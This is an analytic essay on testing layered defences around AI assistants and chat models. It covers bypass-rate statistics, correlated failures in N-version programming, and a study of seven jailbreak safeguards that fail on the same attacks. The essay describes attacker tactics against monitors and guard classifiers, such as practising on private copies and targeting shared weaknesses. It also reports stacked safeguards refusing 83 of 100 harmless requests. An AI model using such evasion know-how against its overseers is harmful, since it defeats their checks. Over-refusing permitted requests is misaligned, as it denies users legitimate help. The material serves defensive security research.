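Testing human approval mostly means testing what the approval screen shows. If it shows only a request to send an e-mail to an outside address, the reviewer can't tell that a stranger's message prompted the request. To catch tired reviewers, Schneider's companion guide suggests stricter scrutiny once they approve more than 95 per cent of requests, but reviewers would ordinarily exceed that rate if the assistant usually does what its users want. Planting occasional fake attacks among the requests would test more directly whether reviewers still notice attacks.

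### What 300 tests can show

Repeating an identical test of a fixed rule is of little use, but the goal check needs many tests because its result is a rate.

Suppose that 45 of 300 attacks get past it, which is 15 per cent. If the tests are independent, the standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.021

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 11 and 19 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. Schneider considers 30 to 50 tests enough for a rough estimate where little is at stake. At a rate of 15 per cent, that many tests give a margin of 10 to 13 points.

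If none of the 300 attacks gets through, the control's true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent. A control that misses one attack in a hundred has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of stopping all 300, which is about 5 per cent. Under the statistical "rule of three", the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n after n tests without a miss.

These margins account only for chance variation. If the 300 attacks are really 60 attacks, each worded five ways, and the wording never changes the result, the tester has 9 bypasses in 60 tests. That is still 15 per cent, but the margin is 9 points instead of 4.

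The measured success rate also depends on which attacks the testers choose. If half are crude and get through 2 per cent of the time, and half are subtle and get through 28 per cent of the time, the average is 15 per cent. An attacker who knows that subtle attacks work better will send only those, so the company should plan for a rate of 28 per cent.

Errors by the grader can distort the rate further. With hundreds of tests, an automated grader usually decides whether each attack got past the control. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of the real bypasses and wrongly reports a bypass for 5 per cent of the blocked attacks. For a control with a true rate of 15 per cent, the grader will report about

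0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.18

That is tolerable, but a much better control, with a true rate of 1 per cent, will appear to have a rate of almost 6 per cent, because nearly all the attacks on it fail and the grader can wrongly report any failed attack as a bypass. Missed bypasses make the rate look lower than it is. If the grader misses half of them and reports none in 300 tests, the upper limit on the true rate is 2 per cent instead of 1.

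Schneider recommends that people check a sample of the grader's decisions. The sample has to include attacks that the grader marked as blocked, because any bypasses it missed will be among them.

### Carrying a failure forward

When a control fails a test, Schneider marks it as compromised, follows every path that depends on it and looks at the remaining controls. In his example, the goal check lets 15 per cent of attacks through, and the approval screen shows the action without the reasoning behind it. He concludes that the attack path is viable because the allow-list and the approval screen probably won't stop the attacks that get past the goal check.

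That conclusion leaves out the tool restriction. The direct test assumed that the attacker had already bypassed the content scan and the provenance filter. If we remove those two controls from the cut set, along with the goal check and the approval, the tool restriction and the allow-list remain. Schneider hasn't tested the tool restriction and doesn't give a result for the allow-list. The company therefore depends on two controls of unknown strength, which is worrying but doesn't yet mean that the path is open.

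Deleting the goal check is cautious, since it still stops most attacks. With a measured rate for the later controls, the company can be more precise. Suppose that 10 per cent of the attacks that pass the goal check also pass everything after it. The share that gets through is then

0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent

The 10 per cent rate must be measured on attacks that have already passed the goal check. A rate measured on attacks in general may be too low, because attacks that get past one control are sometimes more likely than average to get past the next.

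Schneider mentions 5 per cent as a limit that a company might set for a path with serious consequences, and says that each organisation has to choose its own. By that standard 1.5 per cent looks comfortable, but it is the chance for a single attempt. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78 per cent

With the 70 per cent goal check from Schneider's slides, 3 per cent of attempts would get through, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 95 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the company would need a success rate of about 0.05 per cent per attempt, or one in 2,000. To show that rate by testing, it would have to run nearly 6,000 attacks without a single success. A company in this position will probably do better to enforce the tool restriction properly than to keep improving the goal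 check.

Real attempts are often not independent. If the controls always produce the same result for the same e-mail, sending it 100 times works no better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than 78 per cent, and can reuse a successful e-mail until the company notices. Failed attempts can also reduce the attacker's chances, as when one obvious attack led Irarrázaval's OpenClaw agent to treat the later e-mails in the batch as suspicious.

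*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it reaches its goal within three trials, because language models don't always respond in the same way. This is a reasonable test of whether an attack is possible, but it doesn't give a bypass rate. An attack that works 15 per cent of the time has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent trials, and so a 61 per cent chance of being recorded as a failure.

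### From "assumed" to "regression-tested"

Schneider labels each control in the tree with one of five evidence levels:

- Assumed: nobody has tested the control.
- Design-reviewed: someone has examined the design but not tested the control.
- Lab-validated: the control has passed a direct test.
- End-to-end validated: a test of the whole attack path has confirmed that it works.
- Regression-tested: the control has passed tests on several versions of the system.

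The labels record only the kind of test, so the results should appear beside them. "Lab-validated" could describe a goal check with a bypass rate of 15 per cent or 1 per cent, depending on where the company set the pass mark. A higher level also does not always imply that the control has met the lower ones. A team can repeat a direct test on every new version and call the control regression-tested without ever having tried the whole path.

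Schneider advises repeating the tests for important controls after changing the model or prompt template or adding a tool. Small changes in the rate will be hard to detect, because two rounds of 300 tests can differ by 5 percentage points by chance even if the true rate is about 15 per cent in both.

End-to-end tests are necessary because a control can work on its own but fail in the system. Direct tests don't show whether an attack can reach the control, whether something in the assistant's memory changes the result, or whether the controls act in the right order. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's control on images acted too late, though it could have passed a direct test.

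But end-to-end tests measure the later controls poorly, since most attacks never reach them. Suppose the content scan and the provenance filter together stop 90 per cent of attacks, and 1.5 per cent of the rest get through everything else, so that 0.15 per cent of all attacks succeed. A tester who runs 300 complete attacks then has a 64 per cent chance of seeing none succeed, and might conclude that the goal check works well even though few attacks reached it. Schneider therefore uses direct tests for most controls and adds end-to-end tests for the paths with the highest risk.

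### Friction and hard barriers

An attacker used to need time to make repeated attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the AI company Anthropic's own tests of a language model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks on them. They warn that defences based on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against attackers who have such models, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly.

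The warning comes at the end of a passage about the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The model found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. But when the model started from an ordinary account on the same machine, it built a working attack in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

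Carlini and colleagues call KASLR a hard barrier. It places the kernel at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can change the memory doesn't know what to change. In one of these attacks, the model still used one flaw to get around KASLR and others to take control. The barrier is hard in the sense that the attacker has to find another flaw to get past it. In an attack tree, such a barrier adds a member to the cut set, and repeating the same attack doesn't remove that member.

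Schneider applies the warning to the e-mail assistant, listing three controls as examples of friction: the goal check with its 15 per cent bypass rate, the approval screen with too little context, and an allow-list that nobody has tested against relays. The goal check fits best, since an automated attacker can try thousands of variations overnight. The approval screen is a less clear example, because a person sees every attempt that gets that far, and a flood of strange requests could either alert the reviewer or tire them out. The allow-list seems misplaced. If it permits a relay, it is a hard barrier with a flaw, and a slow attacker who finds the relay gets through as reliably as a fast one.

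Later evidence on software attacks supports the general warning, with limits. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave AI agents 898 known flaws in real software and two hours to turn each into a working attack. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the defences on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees are among the paper's authors, though the academic authors designed the benchmark.)

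Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives a good example of a hard barrier. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most privileged part. Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. When it later had AI models search for escapes, its logs recorded many attempts by this route, which the change had stopped. The models did find other ways out of the sandbox, so the barrier closed only one branch of the attack tree.

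In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at multi-step attacks but couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. This is weak reassurance about later models, because the institute said the field was already improving rapidly.

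None of these tests involved a goal check or an approval screen. Software is also easier to practise on than a company's e-mail assistant. An agent in ExploitGym could reset its target and try again, while someone who e-mails the assistant may never hear back. But many companies use commercial assistants, and an attacker can buy the same one. ReLeak already automated this kind of practice against Copilot. An attacker can make the first 99 attempts on a private copy, so the company will see only the one that works.

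## Twenty-seven separately written programs: why independent work can fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of two controls gives the share of attacks that get past both only if the controls fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. If so, two controls that each miss one attack in ten will both miss one in a hundred. In the 1980s, two software researchers tested the same assumption of independence on computer programs written separately.

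The twenty-seven programs were written to test N-version programming. In this method, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Every version will probably contain mistakes, but if the mistakes affect different inputs, the other versions will outvote the one that is wrong. Engineers were already using a similar approach with pairs of programs. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

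Independence would also save a lot of testing. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million. If two programs failed independently, a team could test each one to one in 1,000 and multiply the two rates to get one in a million for both failing together.

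### A million simulated radar readings

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students in graduate and final-year classes each write a program from the same specification. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 were at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they sent any questions about the specification by e-mail.

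The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It had to read a set of simulated radar points, check 15 conditions (such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. For each input, it produced 241 yes-or-no results. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

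Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they compare to about twenty years of real use.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent of those tested, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 inputs would be expected to cause more than one failure.

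To check whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P))

Here n is the number of inputs (one million), P is the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input if they fail independently, and K is the number of inputs on which two or more did fail (1,255). The result, z, is how many standard deviations K lies from its expected value. It was 100.51, whereas independent programs would produce a z above 2.33 only one time in a hundred.

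Students working separately still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

### The same mistakes, and different ones

Some students made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, as the specification required. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. The effects differed because the rest of the code differed. The fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed every time the second did.

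Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

Different mistakes could also make programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in completely different parts of the programs. When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

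### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The 1990 reply quotes their objections at length.

They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA study, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answer that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that the UCLA papers don't report how often the programs failed on the same input. This is a good answer, since non-identical faults had made their own programs fail together.

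Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that life-critical software needs more, but said that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students had done their own testing first. They also doubted that more testing would have solved the problem. In another experiment, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. People who design tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

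The critics also complained that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ, whereas UCLA's specification had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson reply that UCLA's was longer because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which leaves less room for differences.

The strongest evidence in the reply is a replication by a group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

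None of this shows how large projects by professional programmers would turn out. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's work experience. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with others, but that is one person. The critics may be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but they had no experimental evidence for this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in the development environment would probably not help much.

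Extra versions still improved reliability on average. When three of the programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a reduction of more than 90%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of more than thirty. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, some groups of three were also considerably less reliable than some single programs.

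### Why varying difficulty is enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Its model covers every program that a certain population of programmers might write for a task. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, which Littlewood and colleagues call the difficulty of the input.

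Now pick two programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the choices are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate, average this over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average, we have

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The model's probability is this term plus the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult.

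Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.02, and 10 per cent are hard, with a failure probability of 0.82. Each program then fails at a rate of

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

Independence predicts that both fail on 0.10² = 0.01, or 1 per cent of inputs. The model gives

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676

or about 6.8 per cent. The variance accounts for the difference of 0.0576.

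The programs do not influence each other, but when one fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one. Before any program runs, the chance that the next input is hard is 10 per cent. After one program fails, that chance rises to 0.082 ÷ 0.10, or 82 per cent, so the other program will probably fail too.

If all inputs had a difficulty of 0.10, each program would still fail on 10 per cent of them, but the two would fail together on only 1 per cent. The average failure rate therefore doesn't show whether two programs are independent. Very reliable programs can be far from independent if the few inputs they fail on are the same, as they were in the experiment.

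Adding more programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. If the system fails only when every program fails, as when any one of several controls can block an attack, a third program lowers the failure rate from 6.8 to 5.5 per cent. If failures were independent, the rate with three programs would be 0.1 per cent. With majority voting, adding programs can increase failures. Three programs reach a wrong majority on about 9.3 per cent of inputs and five on about 9.6 per cent, because most programs fail on a hard input and a larger vote is then more likely to be wrong.

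Eckhardt and Lee give a milder example, in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A designer who assumed independence would use five programs to get a voting system's failure rate below one in a billion, but in the model it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee invented the difficulty figures for illustration, because nobody had yet measured any.

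The model's main limitation is still that estimating θ for a new task requires many separately written programs, which a project with a budget for two doesn't have. The result is also an average over possible pairs. An actual pair might fail together less often than it would if the failures were independent, for example if its two programs never fail on the same input. So a designer has to measure how often the chosen pair fails together, and can't calculate this from the two separate failure rates.

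### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs that people write by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

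The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

To change the earlier example, suppose that method B also has trouble with 10 per cent of inputs, but not the ones that are hard for A. Each program still fails 10 per cent of the time. Now 20 per cent of inputs are hard for one program and easy for the other, and 80 per cent are easy for both, so the joint rate is

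0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0036

This is 0.36 per cent, about a third of the rate expected under independence and a nineteenth of the rate for two programs with the same hard inputs.

There is less evidence that designers can achieve this. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and say nobody could yet justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Even so, the model predicts that using two equally reliable methods that differ in what they handle poorly will lead to fewer joint failures, on average, than using one method twice.

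The condition about equal reliability matters because, if B is much worse than A, a pair of A programs may still fail less often than an A and a B. The methods must also differ in a way that affects the mistakes programmers make. Using a different programming language, for example, would probably not have helped anyone remember that three points are in line when the angle is 180 degrees.

The cost of writing extra versions used to discourage people from trying N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again, now that language models can write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than the 27 students' programs did.

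### The beta factor

Hardware engineers often use a simpler description of shared failure. They divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause, such as a flood or a loss of power, that also defeats its backup. The beta factor, β, is the share of failures that come from the common cause. If two similar components each fail with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

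βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and coincidence 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if failures were independent. The formula also means that, for small p, a backup can reduce failures by a factor of at most about 1/β, here ten, however reliable the components are.

In an attack tree, the common cause is a shared leaf beneath both controls, like the forged invoice that also defeated the call-back check. The analyst gives this leaf a probability of βp, and each control's separate bypass a probability of (1 − β)p. Even if nobody has identified the shared cause, the analyst can include it by adding a leaf labelled "unknown shared cause" and estimating β.

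β is hard to estimate because the estimate should come from tests that record joint failures. A single number also loses information. In the example with easy and hard inputs, β must be about 0.66 to reproduce the 6.8 per cent for two programs. For three programs, the same β gives about 6.6 per cent, while the difficulty model gives 5.5. The beta-factor result is higher because its common cause defeats every component, whereas a hard input defeats only most of them. β also can't be negative in this formula, so it can't describe two methods that compensate for each other's weaknesses.

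### When someone chooses the inputs

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply these ideas to attacks. They argue that probability suits deliberate acts, though some security specialists object, because the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, even if the attacker may know exactly what to do.

An attacker who can defeat one filter can defeat a second copy of it, but copies can still help against other attacks. For example, if an attacker knocks a server offline, a spare server may keep the service running.

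Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to making defences differ. Designers can develop the defences separately and hope that their weaknesses differ, as Knight and Leveson did with the students. They can force a difference by requiring other methods or components. Or they can tailor each defence to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Tailoring offers the most benefit, but designers must know which attacks each defence misses.

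The averages above assume an ordinary mix of inputs, but an attacker can send only the hard ones. The table applies this to two filters with the failure rates from the earlier examples. In the last row, the filters have different weaknesses, but one input in a thousand is hard for both.

| Hard inputs of the two filters | Both miss, ordinary mix of inputs | Both miss, attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
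| The same | 6.8% | 67% |
| Completely different | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| Different, except for 0.1% of all inputs | 0.42% | 67% |

The small overlap hardly changes the average, but an attacker who finds it does as well as they would against two filters with identical weaknesses. Ordinary testing could easily miss it, because a tester who draws 300 inputs at random from the ordinary mix has a 74 per cent chance of never trying one that is hard for both filters.

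## Seven safeguards around a chat model: do they fail on the same attacks?

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) put seven safeguards around a chat model, attacked them separately and together, and counted how often they failed on the same attacks. Knight and Leveson had tested the students' programs for the same kind of shared failure. The safeguards study appeared in August 2026, and a later revision changed its main conclusion.

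The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the results don't carry over directly to indirect prompt injections such as EchoLeak. The tests used 100 harmful requests, two automated attack methods and two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Most of the results come from Vicuna, which is much easier to attack. Alotaibi and colleagues say the study doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for the largest models or commercial systems.

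The seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for odd-looking text without using a neural network
- a guard classifier, a separate language model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe
- two probes, which look for signs of a harmful request in the chat model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one in the middle
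- a refusal-priming prompt, an added instruction that makes the chat model readier to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which has the chat model answer several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority

An attack succeeds only if every safeguard lets it through and the chat model then gives a harmful answer. In an attack tree, this is one path with seven controls, plus the model's own training to refuse.

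### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

Suppose that two safeguards see the same prompts. Write p₁ and p₂ for their bypass rates and r for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss independently. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

To see why, score each miss as 1 and each block as 0. The covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation r is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula.

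If both safeguards miss one attack in ten and r is 0.4, the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046

That is 4.6 per cent instead of the 1 per cent that independence predicts. Once an attack has got past one of the safeguards, the other misses it 46 per cent of the time. (The two programs with identical hard inputs in the difficulty model had an r of 0.64.)

### Same request, same prompt, whole stack

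"Failing on the same attacks" can mean three different things, and Alotaibi and colleagues measure each of them.

An attacker can get the same request past two safeguards by using a different prompt for each. The researchers measure this by having the attacker work on each safeguard separately and counting the requests that get past both.

The same prompt can get past both. Here every safeguard receives an identical collection of prompts. The formula above is about this case.

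Or an attacker can face the whole stack, adapting each prompt to all the safeguards at once.

In an attack tree, a prompt that gets past one control must also get past the others on the path. It doesn't matter whether those controls would have stopped a different prompt for the same request. But a test that runs the same prompts against every control uses a fixed collection, and an attacker can write new ones. To learn how its remaining controls would hold up against someone who keeps trying, a company has to attack them together.

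### A correlation of 0.62 with no safeguards

When the attacker worked on each safeguard separately, the same requests tended to succeed. Across the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. With the bypass rates in the example above, a correlation of that size would make the joint miss rate five or six times higher than if the safeguards failed independently.

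Alotaibi and colleagues then ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62, and this agreement could only come from the requests, the attack and the grading. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from this baseline. Five of the fifteen pairs had correlations above 0.62, but the highest exceeded it by only 0.026, while the three estimates averaged to get 0.62 differed from each other by up to 0.094.

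The safeguards' failures were correlated, but the experiment gives no reason to blame any particular pairing. Most of the correlation comes from the requests, because attacks on Vicuna succeed more often for some requests than for others. Allowing for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removes 71 per cent of the average correlation, and a fitted statistical model puts the share at 83 per cent. Varying difficulty had the same effect on the students' programs. On Llama-2, however, the share was only 34 per cent.

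The original version of the study had no such baseline. It reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 and suggested that the safeguards fail together because they all surround the same model. A flaw in its random numbers could also make the attacks on two inactive safeguards repeat the same search. The revision corrects this and no longer finds support for the shared-model explanation. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) still quotes the old range.

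A language model graded the answers and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same one, so one of the researchers labelled 618 of them by hand, mostly the hard cases. The researcher judged more of these answers harmful than the model had, but with the new labels the baseline was 0.59 and none of the fifteen pairs exceeded it.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with the baseline is that some of the safeguards blocked almost nothing. In the same-prompt test, the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30. Attacking a safeguard that never reacts is the same as attacking the unprotected model, so two such safeguards should match the baseline almost by definition. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both let everything through. The experiment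 therefore provides little evidence on whether two working safeguards would fail together.

Alotaibi and colleagues recommend always scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts to show whether a safeguard makes a difference. A count of blocked prompts alone can mislead. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those would have succeeded against the unprotected model.

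### The guard classifier and a second attacker

One attack method was a search program, which tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other was a language model acting as the attacker, which tried 24. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a harmful answer from Vicuna, and the share of 100 harmless requests that Vicuna failed to answer.

| Safeguard | Search program succeeds | Attacker model succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
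|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Guard classifier | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The guard classifier cut the search program's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. The aggregator helped slightly, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. A company that tested only with the search program would keep the guard classifier and probably remove the rest.

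The attacker model got past the guard 19 per cent of the time with about a thirtieth of the attempts, so effort can't explain the difference. Alotaibi and colleagues say the guard is still useful because 81 per cent of those attacks failed. But 78 per cent failed with no safeguard at all. Against this attacker, the guard barely mattered. (The comparison may be a little unfair to it, because the attacks on each safeguard started from prompts that the attack on the unprotected model had already improved.)

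The refusal-priming prompt showed the reverse pattern: it did not help against the search program but was the best of the seven safeguards against the attacker model. The two safeguards therefore seem to cover different attackers, which is a better argument for layered defence than any of the correlations. Each bypass rate in an attack tree should also be labelled with the attack that produced it. The likelihood filter is an even clearer example of why, since it blocked every prompt from one older, fixed attack and none from the search program.

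The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11, but such low values don't prove that the guard fails on different requests. The search program got past the guard on 3 per cent of attempts and past the likelihood filter on 72 per cent. The two can't fail together more often than the guard fails, so the joint rate is at most 3 per cent, which caps r at about 0.11. The measured correlation was 0.11, so practically every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

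### What remains when the guard fails

On a diagram, an attacker who bypasses the guard classifier still has six controls to defeat. In the same-prompt test, the guard let through only 14 of the 800 prompts, too few to judge how well those six would do. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore removed the guard and had the search program attack the other six as a stack.

Without the guard, the attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time against the other six safeguards. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no safeguards, so the six together stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The aggregator, the most effective of the six, reduced the rate to 65 per cent on its own. With all seven safeguards in place, the rate was 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent for the guard alone.

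The minimal cut set has seven members, but against the search program the guard is close to being a single point of failure. The diagram doesn't show this. Removing the guard is a pessimistic way to model its failure, because the attacker may then use prompts that the guard would have blocked. A real attacker has to find prompts that also get past the guard. The other six safeguards might do better or worse against those, and 14 prompts are too few to tell which.

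A company that tried to predict the 57 per cent by multiplying the six success rates from separate tests would get 14 per cent, which is far too low. Each rate already reflects Vicuna's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times.

Alotaibi and colleagues use a more sensible estimate, the share of requests that succeeded against all six safeguards in separate attacks. This estimate is 47 per cent, which is still 10 points too low. They also assembled four pairs of safeguards, for which the estimates were 7 to 9 points too low. No pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

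They attribute the gap to safeguards interacting once assembled. For the pairs, chance may be enough. Take two attacks on the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 0.74, and the baseline correlation of 0.62. The share of requests that succeed in both runs is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Counting only the requests that succeed twice therefore lowers the figure by 7 points even when there are no safeguards to interact. An attacker facing the real stack needs to get lucky in only one search, but the estimate counts a request only if a separate search succeeds against each safeguard. Whichever explanation is right, combining the results of separate tests makes the stack look safer than it is, and the remedy is to test attacks against the whole stack.

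Llama-2 gave a similar result from a lower starting point. Its six safeguards let through 6.3 per cent of attacks, against an estimate of 1.3 per cent, and did no better than the strongest one alone. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks. But when so few attacks succeed, the correlations become too unstable to use. Three repeats of the baseline on Llama-2 gave 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. Alotaibi and colleagues concede that their method works best on weak safeguards and can't yet reveal much about strong ones, the ones companies would want to know about.

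### Eighty-three refusals in a hundred

Extra safeguards also refuse harmless requests. The researchers measured this with 100 harmless requests written to match the harmful ones in subject. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one refused 60 of the 100, so the natural prediction is that the full stack would refuse the same 60. The stack refused 83, including all of those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

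Chance in the attack can't explain this gap, because nobody was attacking and all three repeats gave the same figure. Interaction between the safeguards is a convincing explanation here. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator change what the chat model writes, rather than simply blocking or admitting a request, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

The guard classifier alone refused 26 of the harmless requests and let through 3 per cent of the attacks. Adding the other six safeguards led to 57 more refusals of harmless requests and reduced the share of attacks let through by one percentage point, which may be due to chance. If the guard then fails, the other six still refuse 82 in 100 harmless requests but let through more than half of the attacks.

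These rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests deliberately resemble harmful ones. At a threshold where the middle probe blocked about 1 per cent of general instructions, it blocked 26 per cent of these. A commercial product could not operate with a rate close to 83 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's production safeguards flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those safeguards cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes a low rate easier to achieve.

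### Safeguards that work, and still overlap

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides better evidence on whether working safeguards fail together, using a newer chat model, Google's Gemma 4. Karne gave seven monitors, including four text classifiers, the same harmful requests and compared their misses. Although nobody adapted the requests to defeat the monitors, 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent.

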